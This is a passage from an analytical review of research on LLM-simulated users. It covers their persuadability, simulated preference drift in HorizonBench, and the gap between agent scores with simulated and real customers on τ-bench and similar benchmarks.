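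Giving a simulator the person's real starting view helped most. When the models had to guess it from demographics and personality, all six got the range of views wrong, and their final views were then wrong too. Pohl and colleagues also gave three of the models the starting view without the demographics and personality scores, which made no consistent difference. They warn that errors may accumulate in a longer discussion, where each new view is the starting point for the next change, but they tested only one step.

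Other studies disagree about whether simulators are too easy or too hard to persuade. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, showed 341 people, and models playing them, other participants' opinions on political statements. Changes of view followed those opinions more closely in 11 of the 12 models than in people, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. All 12 models can run on a university's own computers, and most were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

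Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that models playing users accepted arguments that had not persuaded the real people and rejected arguments that had. (This is a different Chen from the author of the sales study.) They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models played the posters and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had persuaded the real poster and one that had not. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the persuasive replies but also 75% of the others, while GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% and 27%. How readily a simulator accepts arguments therefore depends heavily on the model, and neither of these two distinguished well between the replies that had worked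 and those that had not. The real posters may not have marked every reply that influenced them, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct.

### What makes simulators move

In a dialogue, simulated people may respond to repetition more than to arguments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people over several turns and asked for their view after each message. They then sorted 84 participants into two groups. In one group, 44 people moved by only 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 moved by 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The sorting method always produces groups, so this doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. But it fits Pohl and colleagues' finding that people change their views less often than simulators do, but by more when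 they do change them.

The researchers then replaced GPT-5's arguments with one sentence, repeated every turn, stating only that the claim was true or that it was false. This moved ordinary simulators' views about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one dialogue about Internet censorship, the arguments left the simulated person's view almost unchanged, at 3 out of 100, while repetition moved it to 92. No human participants heard only the repeated sentence, so the claim that people would resist it is plausible but untested.

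To make the simulator steadier, Moore and colleagues kept its beliefs outside the language model, in a small network of related claims with a probability attached to each. A model splits the persuader's message into separate points, a program uses them to adjust the probabilities, and the model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. This simulator moved 7 points less in response to repetition than to arguments. A language-model judge gave it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulator. However, it was barely better than the ordinary simulator at predicting what people ended up believing, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The high score for human-likeness is therefore not good evidence that the simulator's beliefs change as people's do.

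Simulated users can appear to be persuaded even when they read no relevant arguments. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared simulated voters with 526 Americans who took part in an organised policy discussion in 2019. After the discussion, the real voters' hostility to the other party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading the briefing material, simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile with GPT-5.1, between 1.04 and 1.42 points less hostile with three other models, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3. This comparison is not fair, because the real voters also talked to one another. More tellingly, when simulated voters instead read articles about pasta, gardening and chess, their hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than three times the human change.

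In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six simulated Koreans debate a policy question. Between 35% and 50% of the participants changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then repeated the debates without letting participants see one another's messages. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same split of opinion as in the original debates. Asking the question again without any discussion changed 16% of the answers. Much of the apparent persuasion in these debates is therefore either response noise or the effect of the model reading its own earlier messages.

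In all six models, far fewer participants changed sides when each began by restating its position in one line. This may explain why simulators seem too changeable in opinion studies and too steady in tests of agents. The simulated customer in τ-bench rereads its written goal before every message, which probably works like a constant reminder. It may therefore keep its choice of lamp despite a good argument for a brighter one, though the same model might waver for no reason if it had no written goal.

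## Preferences that change over weeks and months

Simulated users whose preferences change over several months usually change them suddenly, on a date set in the program. Real preferences may sometimes change that way, but they also drift, waver and revert. Suppose the customer with the desk lamp has an assistant that remembers her from one month to the next. In March she tells it that she likes dim light. In May she mentions that she has taken up drawing, and in June she asks for a lamp for her new table. A good assistant would infer that she may now want brighter light. To test for this fairly, a developer needs simulated users whose tastes change about as often and as much as people's do.

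Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data from people to set both figures in *HorizonBench*. In their comparison of ten benchmarks for long-term memory and personalisation, it is the only one that used human data this way.

### Ratings before and after a planned event

The study surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, at intervals of about two weeks. In every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on subjects such as spicy food, crowds and competition. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then picked and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The data set contains 83,024 ratings.

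Li and colleagues measured how often events change preferences, using the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings from both surveys. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5% of events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The percentage depends heavily on the three-point threshold, which they chose to capture large changes.

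| Smallest move counted | Events in which two to five ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that moved in those events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 |

The participants were unusual in that nearly all were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They also chose the events and planned them in advance, so the figures may not apply to unplanned events such as redundancy or bereavement.

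### How much of the movement could be noise

Response noise would have moved some of the ratings even if nothing had happened. Suppose noise alone moves each rating by three or more points with probability p, independently of the others. If K is the number of ratings that move that far, the share of events that would qualify without any real change is

P(2 ≤ K ≤ 5) = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − p⁶

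| Chance that noise moves a rating by three or more points (p) | Events that qualify with no real change |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% |
| 12.9% | 17.5% |

At 10%, noise would produce a figure of 11.4%, nearly two-thirds of the one observed, and only about 7% of events would have changed anyone's preferences. Some real change would remain, because 11.4% is still below the confidence interval. At 12.9%, noise would explain the whole observed figure.

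Li and colleagues do not report how often ratings move this far in two ordinary weeks, so the right value of p is unknown. If we assume normally distributed errors and a reliability of 0.67, which is typical of opinion questions, p is roughly 4% when people's ratings of a preference have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 12% when it is 2 points. Noise would then account for 2% to 16% of events, so the 17.5% could be mostly real change or almost entirely noise.

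The qualifying events had an average of 2.61 large moves each, compared with the 2.2 expected if independent noise explained everything. Large moves therefore tended to occur together, which favours real change, because an event could have changed several related preferences at once. However, they would also occur together if some participants were much more careless than others. If 14% of participants answered at random and p was 8% for everyone else, 17.5% of events would qualify, with an average of 2.6 large moves, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The surveys included attention checks, which make it unlikely that as many as 14% answered at random, but milder differences in carelessness could have some of the same effect.

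The criterion also misses some real changes, because it excludes events that changed only one preference, however much, or that shifted several by two points. The rate at which events change what people like could therefore be higher than 17.5%.

Li and colleagues released data that could show whether the events caused the changes in ratings, but they do not report the comparisons needed. Participants rated the same 52 preferences in every survey, so anyone can calculate how much ratings change in a normal two weeks. Some planned events never took place, and the study left these out of its estimate. If ratings changed as much after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trip was probably not the cause. Later surveys also repeated the questions about earlier events, so researchers could apply the three-answer test for separating noise from true change.

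They also don't report how well people predicted their own ratings. In the first survey, participants forecast their ratings for two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve weeks later, and most later surveys asked for new forecasts. Economists have found that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a tendency called projection bias. If that holds here, the preferences of a simulator built from what people say they will want would change too little.

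### From survey figures to simulated users

HorizonBench's program turns these figures into six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. It keeps a record of each user's preferences, with links between related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant. If u_t is the record at conversation t, then u_t = u_{t−1} unless a life event changes it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a figure within the human confidence interval. Otherwise, the record stays the same.
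2. When there is a change, the program picks two to five linked preferences. A language model then writes an event that would explain the change and a clearly different new value for each preference.
3. In a short conversation, the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences.
4. Language models write the later conversations from the updated record, so the user may or may not reveal the new preferences.
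5. Once a preference has gone unmentioned for at least 30 days, the program can set a question about it, with five possible replies from an assistant. One reply fits the current preference. If the preference has changed, another fits the old one.

One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, asks her assistant for comforting stories in September after a breakup. Several events follow, including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, and by November her recorded preference is for step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The correct reply is a three-step plan, because a story would follow her outdated preference.

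This user may not have changed. She may always have liked stories when she is heartbroken and plans when she has a debate the next day. *Beyond Static Profiles*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues, distinguishes stable preferences from situational ones, which depend on the context and can conflict with one another. A record with a single current value leaves little room for situational preferences.

Preferences do not always change suddenly. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a study of how assistants should update their memory, simulates four patterns of change: abrupt, gradual, recurring and context-switching. HorizonBench simulates abrupt changes, but its users cannot gradually come to like brighter lamps, even though most changes in the human ratings were smaller than three points. It also has no users who want bright light every winter and dim light every summer, because an old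 preference returns only if another event happens to restore it.

The simulated users don't waver either. If some of the 17.5% is noise, the program has turned ordinary wavering into lasting changes. Its users would change their preferences too often but be too consistent between changes. An assistant would never have to decide whether a surprising request reflected a new preference or a temporary departure from the old one.

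Finally, these simulators let only outside events change the user's preferences, so they would miss any influence from the assistant itself. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in the future. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief, and the researchers then ran a month-long study to see whether it lasted.

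### Benchmarks in which the newest preference is always right

Other benchmarks script changes of preference, mostly more simply. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has questions that pair an older preference with a newer one, and counts only the newer one as correct. In LongMemEval-S, a common test of assistants' memory, 78 of the 500 questions are about information the user has since updated, according to *ContextFact* (2026). *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes controlled changes to people's favourite genres in a partly synthetic film dataset. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) is harder because its 56 users reveal their preferences only in fragments of past activity, which the assistant must separate from irrelevant actions.

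Like τ-bench, these benchmarks need a single correct answer. When that answer always follows the user's latest statement, an assistant can get full marks by accepting every new remark. But if a real customer asks for a dim lamp five times and then a bright one, the last request may be a slip, and the assistant would do better to ask.

In results from Hossain and colleagues, a memory system that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7% of genuine changes, but also 41.2% of updates it should have ignored, which came from sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints. Language models wrote the test conversations too, so the figures don't show how often real users would confuse an assistant in this way.

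*HABIT-Bench* (2026) comes closer to addressing wavering. It tests whether an assistant can tell when many weak signs over a long period amount to a habit, and whether the assistant allows for exceptions and for habits that have ended.

### How assistants cope with changed preferences

Most assistants do badly on HorizonBench. Of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested on all 4,245 questions, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the user's history. When they also included questions that only three or four of the five got wrong, the average score rose from about 27% to 39%.

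When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the figure would be 25%, and all 25 models were above that. But 25% is easy to exceed, because the outdated reply is usually the only wrong one with any support in the user's history. The models also scored only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones (25.1% against 27.9%), so most of the difficulty comes from something other than change.

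A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. In another version, the user also said outright what had changed.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
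|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not improve scores, although it cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 5,000. Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, so both models often failed to infer the change from evidence in their input. The result is more convincing for GPT-6 Astra, because adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox did not change its score. The same sentence raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so some of its 11-point gain may be due to chance or to simply adding a sentence.

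Search tools don't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking the same number of messages at random would. A message about taking up drawing, for example, may share no words with a later question about lamps. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell by about ten points when it was given the search results instead of the full history.

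For 60 of the questions, three annotators saw the user's old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority picked the intended value 86.7% of the time. This shows that readers usually infer the same thing from an event as the program does, but not that a real person's preferences would have changed.

The human ratings suggest that a single event often would not change a user's preferences. Large moves in the 17.5% of events that qualified make up only about 8% of the ratings for all 470 events, even though participants had picked preferences that the event might affect. Counting events with just one large move, or with six, would raise this share. In HorizonBench, by contrast, 59% of the questions are about changed preferences. With real users, an assistant that heard about a single event and stuck to the old preference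 might be right most of the time. HorizonBench is good evidence that models overlook implied changes, but it probably exaggerates how often this would matter.

### Real and invented interests from one day to the next

Another comparison seems to show that synthetic users change too little. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, assembled three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, into a data set called OmniBehavior. (Neither this Chen nor Xu took part in the sales or persuasion studies.) A language model gave each video or other item an interest category. The researchers then measured how much each user's categories changed between consecutive days:

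drift = 1 − (categories that appear on both days ÷ categories that appear on either day)

The fraction in brackets is called the Jaccard overlap. If someone watches videos about cooking, football and lamps on Monday, and cooking and news on Tuesday, one category out of four appears on both days, so the drift is 0.75.

Average drift was 0.63 for the Kuaishou users and 0.17 in LoCoMo, a collection of invented conversations for testing memory. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had language models write these conversations from personas and timelines of events, then had people check and edit them. Chen and colleagues conclude that synthetic users fail to reproduce how real interests change over time.

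The evidence for this is weak, because the measure can be high for someone whose interests never change. Suppose each of a person's fixed interests has probability q of appearing on a given day. A category that appears on at least one of two days will appear on both with probability q/(2 − q), so the expected drift is 1 − q/(2 − q). With q at 54% the drift is 0.63, and with q at 91% it is 0.17. People with stable tastes could therefore produce both averages if each conversation covered more of a person's interests than a day's viewing did.

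The two sources also record different things. A video platform's recommendation system picks much of what people watch, so the system may cause a change of topic. In LoCoMo, two speakers chat about their lives, and editors checked that their statements were consistent over time, which probably reduces drift. The conversations are also far apart. According to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), one pair of speakers has 30 chats in eight months, so few pairs of consecutive days can both have a chat. A fairer test would show simulated users the same videos that real users saw.

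In OmniBehavior's main experiment, language models received a Kuaishou user's profile and past activity and predicted what that user would do next, such as liking a video, buying a product or replying to customer service. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. Three people who attempted a sample of the tasks averaged 56.1.

The researchers also calculated how often each user took each of 19 actions, such as liking or sharing. Among real users, the differences within one person's history were about 0.29 times as large as the differences between people. For simulated users, the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87. Real people evidently have lasting habits that set them apart, and the simulators reproduced these poorly. The higher ratio could mean that each simulated user was less consistent or that they were all more alike. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation,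 which fits the earlier finding that simulated survey respondents lack the lasting differences found between real ones.

Judging by the logs, a wish to buy something can also build up slowly. For 180 purchases and similar decisions, a language model searched the user's history for the steps that led to each one, and people checked the results. More than 60% of the decisions drew on something from over three days earlier. One user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, came across its products in several parts of the app, and bought something 12 days later during a live broadcast. A simulated customer whose preferences jump from one value to another would not reproduce this gradual build-up. But the researchers started from decisions people had made, so their figures leave out interests that faded before leading to a decision.

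## Whether simulated users inflate the scores of task agents

Customer-service agents usually score higher with simulated users than with real people, but the size of the gap depends on the simulator and on who the people are. In the larger of the two studies that used real people in τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that a GPT-5.2 agent passed 63.6% of its conversations with them. The same agent passed more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest pass rate with any of them was 77.8%.

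The 14-point gap is the largest among 31 simulators, so it isn't typical. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about four points. Four models trained to imitate people gave scores below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

The human sample may also have been too competent. A language model graded each participant's role-play and survey answers, and the researchers kept only the conversations it passed. One criterion was whether the participant had followed the task instructions with reasonable effort. Of 51 conversations that one of the researchers also graded, the model rejected 15, six of which the researcher would have kept. Participants who lost track of the task were probably more likely both to be rejected and to end up with the wrong order, so the agent might have scored below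 63.6% with an unfiltered group.

### How simulated customers make the work easier

Simulated customers tend to volunteer information that people give only when asked. In one task, a customer returns an air purifier. The human participant gave just a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, later said "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, stated which item it wanted to return and how it wanted the refund, and finished in three turns.

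Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar difference outside customer service. They compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An agent that receives the whole request at once has less to find out and keep track of.

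Simulated customers are also more polite. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. And when something goes wrong, simulators more often work round it. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking and the human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised in a similar situation, asked for help finding the right booking, and later told the agent which one it could start with. Overall, 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages suggested a different approach, compared with 8.4% of people's. (These counts come from matching words in all the customer's messages, so they don't show how customers reacted to particular errors.)

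Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not change one behaviour at a time to measure how much each adds to the score. In a small test on 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the agent's success rates moved further from the rates it had with people.

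Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same problem when they reused 483 of the human conversations. The agent succeeded in 61% of these. With three ordinary simulators, its success rate differed from that by 9 to 21 percentage points. When they added personas made by the method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the gap grew to between 22 and 45 points, although a language-model judge found it harder to tell these simulated customers from people. They report only the size of each gap, not its direction, so some of these simulators may have made the agent look worse than it is.

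### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how people and simulators communicate, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. Each is an average of several scores of the form

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A perfect match would score 100. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

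ECE, the calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success with simulated users and its success with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. To score people on the same index, they compared three groups of participants with one another.

| Customer | Communication | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE | USI |
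|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of any simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked fourth from the bottom, yet its ECE was as low as people's. A developer who chooses a simulator by its USI could therefore get an unrealistic success rate, because five-sixths of the index measures things other than the realism of that rate.

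Two groups of people also produce different results, with an ECE of 0.081, so much of a simulator's ECE may be the same kind of chance variation. A simulator can't have inflated the agent's overall score by more than its ECE, because the overall gap can't be larger than the average of the gaps at each level. Half of the 31 simulators had an ECE of 0.123 or less, which limits any inflation to about 12 points.

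### Harder and easier tasks

Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller overall gap, but a large one on some tasks. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible result, from no passes in five to five passes in five. Participants in four countries then attempted these 18 tasks with the same agent. The study calculates calibration error as

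ECE = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

The two largest gaps for American participants were at these levels:

- Tasks that the agent never passed with simulated users had a 30.8% success rate with people, a gap of |30.8 − 0| = 30.8 points.
- Tasks that it passed 60% of the time with simulated users had a 39.0% success rate with people, a gap of |39.0 − 60| = 21.0 points.

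The ECE over all six levels was 15.1 points. The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. It was 45.2% with Americans. If the levels had similar numbers of conversations, these figures imply that at the other four levels the agent never did better with people than with simulated users, and did about 10 points worse on average. The simulated users therefore made the hardest tasks look too hard and most of the others look too easy.

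### How much of the pattern is chance

Regression to the mean would have produced some of this pattern even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. If the agent has a 20% chance of passing a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), and the task will then count as one that it never passes. With new users, human or simulated, its success rate should return to about 20%. The agent should also do worse the next time on tasks that it passed five times out of five.

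Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to determine a task's difficulty and the simulated success rate they compared with people's, and they report no correction for this. If we assume that every success rate was equally likely before the runs, a task that the agent passed k times out of five has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new runs. This is 14% for tasks that scored 0% in the original runs and 86% for those that scored 100%. The average shift across the six levels is 8.6 points, more than half of the reported ECE. The shift is smaller, at around 5 points, if tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails are more common than others.

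A later experiment in the same study can be used to check this. The researchers asked the simulated customers to be less polite, ran the 18 tasks another five times, and found that 11 of them changed difficulty level. They took this as evidence that the difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the assumption above, we would expect about 11 tasks to change level even if the prompt stayed the same.

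Regression doesn't fully explain the results, because it would raise the hardest tasks from 0% to about 14%, not to the observed 30.8%, and would hardly move the tasks at 60%, where people did much worse. But each level has only three tasks, and an unusual choice of three could easily shift a level's success rate by 10 points, so the results for particular levels are weak evidence. A better design would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with people. Zhou and colleagues' study is less prone to regression because it measures a task's difficulty by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators.

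The difference in the overall average is more trustworthy. Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with four altered prompts, one asking for less politeness and three giving the customer a name and city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. The averages were 46.7%, 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8%, with a mean of about 50%. Simulated users therefore seem to have inflated the agent's score by about five points compared with Americans. But the lowest of the four averages was only 1.5 points above the American figure, so this gap is uncertain too.

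### The choice of people and simulator

The five-point gap comes from only some of the American participants. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, based on how participants described themselves.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
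| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The first group's success rate was almost the same as with simulated users, so there was no inflation on average. For the second group, the inflation was about 11 points. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the older group of African American Vernacular English speakers included only 22 people. The agent performed the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

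The average gap between an agent's scores with simulated users and with real users depends on whom the researchers recruited. A study with fewer speakers of African American Vernacular English would have found less inflation, although the agent would have served those speakers just as badly. A developer who subtracts the average gap from a simulated score will still overestimate how well the agent serves some customers.

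The score also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference is larger than the gap between people and simulated users in the same study.

Newer tests have found smaller differences between simulators. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, replacing GPT-6 Luna with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the simulated user changed the average success of six agents by between −0.12 and +1.98 points. Between 7% and 14% of the individual results changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across simulators was 2.2 points. These results suggest that the choice of simulator model has little effect on average scores, but simulators that agree with one another may still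 all differ from people, for example by volunteering too much information.

### Different causes of failure

The agent also fails for different reasons with people than with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched by task difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | With people | With simulated users |
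|---|---|---|
| The customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer and agent together | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The researchers attribute the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and following only part of the instructions. Some of these errors would matter in a real shop. If a customer asks for a dim lamp but misreads the agent's list and orders a bright one, a good agent should notice the mismatch. Other errors count as errors only because someone else wrote the participant's goal. A participant who skips the second of two assigned requests fails the task, but a real customer who makes only one request may not want anything else.

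In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as passes. Participants can be wrong too, since someone who has forgotten a detail of the task won't notice that the agent left it out. Still, a 14-point gap in the program's scores does not mean that 14 more customers in every hundred would be dissatisfied.

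Simulators also make mistakes that lower an agent's score. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), an ordinary simulator based on Qwen3-235B failed to follow the workflow in 137 of 500 conversations. In half of the errors, it skipped a step, did things in the wrong order or moved to a fallback too early. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so it caused almost none of these failures.

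Developers have good reason to fix this kind of mistake, because it penalises agents that did nothing wrong. The prompt in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a later model in the GLM series, tells the simulated customer to answer strictly from its original instruction when confirming a request, even if the agent offers a list of options. *EgoBench* (2026), a test of agents that also process video, gives simulated users a lower grade for "resilience" if they switch to another product because the agent recommends it. These fixes make scoring fairer, but they also remove customers who waver. Mistakes that make the agent's work too easy are harder to notice, because nobody investigates the tasks an agent passes. Fixes may therefore push scores upwards over time.

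### What people with assigned goals cannot show

Neither human study can show how much an agent's score would fall if customers changed their minds, because both gave participants a goal. Seshadri and colleagues told participants, "You want to complete all the requests mentioned in the instructions," and asked them not to invent any information. In the other study, the model that graded the role-play could remove anyone who abandoned the goal.

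The tasks include some reversals, but these were scripted in advance. In one of the 18 tasks, the customer has bought a 500 ml water bottle and now wants the one-litre size. She changed her mind before the conversation starts, and her new wish is as fixed as any other. The gaps of 5 and 14 points therefore measure the effects of people's style, reticence and misunderstandings, but not of most real changes of mind.

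Researchers can estimate that missing part by making simulated customers deliberately awkward and measuring how much worse the agent does. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested five agents with four kinds of awkward customer on 157 τ-bench tasks. The table shows success rates for the two strongest agents.

| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B |
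|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Asks for services the agent can't provide | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Goes off topic | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Impatient | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Sends very short or unfinished messages | 45.4% | 39.3% |

Going off topic did the most harm. Impatience and short messages hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini, which casts some doubt on the idea that politeness and full sentences explain most of the inflation. But although these simulated customers are difficult to talk to, they never forget or change a request. A separate program tracks what the customer has said and makes it supply any part of the instruction it has left out, and the researchers reran any conversation that was still incomplete.

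### Agents facing customers who revise what they said

Agents' scores fall much more when customers correct themselves. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents with 14 kinds of simulated caller, using GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and caller. The callers differed in how and when they gave information, but the underlying facts and the correct outcome stayed the same. Agents passed 66% of cases with plain, cooperative callers and fewer with each of the other 13 kinds. When callers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, agents passed less than half as many cases as with cooperative callers.

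The main reason was that the agents acted too soon. They often issued a payout, disabled an access key or closed the chat as soon as the caller first named a booking or account, and then did not undo this when the caller corrected themselves. Devanathan and colleagues recommend that agents ask for confirmation before any action that changes a record. The agents in τ-bench's shop already have to do this, so users' self-corrections might lower their scores less.

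The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers gave each case only one kind of caller. If the self-correcting callers happened to get harder cases, some of the drop comes from the cases, though it would take a large imbalance to explain a fall of more than 33 points. Running every case with both a cooperative and a self-correcting caller would show how much of the drop comes from the callers.

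*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating a real change of mind than a test in which a caller corrects a slip, because that caller wanted the same thing all along. In the paper's test, a model asks a simulated client what software to build and then writes a requirements document. The researchers based three client personas on records of real developers talking to coding agents. One is an expert whose goals stay the same, one is vague, and one, the "Mind Changer", revises the requirements during the conversation.

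A document gets one point for each requirement it covers, loses one for each it violates, and gets none for those it leaves out. Over six models and 341 projects, these points averaged 0.609 with the expert and 0.439 with the Mind Changer. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, fell from 0.842 to 0.659. But the average with the vague client was 0.433, almost the same as with the Mind Changer, and the expert gave more detailed answers than either of them. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of changing one's mind. A fair control would be a client who gives as much detail as the Mind Changer but revises nothing.

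Noticing a new request is also easier than fulfilling it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains customer-service tasks in which the customer moves from one goal to another, for example from checking transactions to disputing one. An agent "recovers" if it acknowledges the new goal and does not hand the customer over to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But GPT-4o's overall task score, which gives partial credit, was 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less often (79.2%) but had a higher task score (69.9%).

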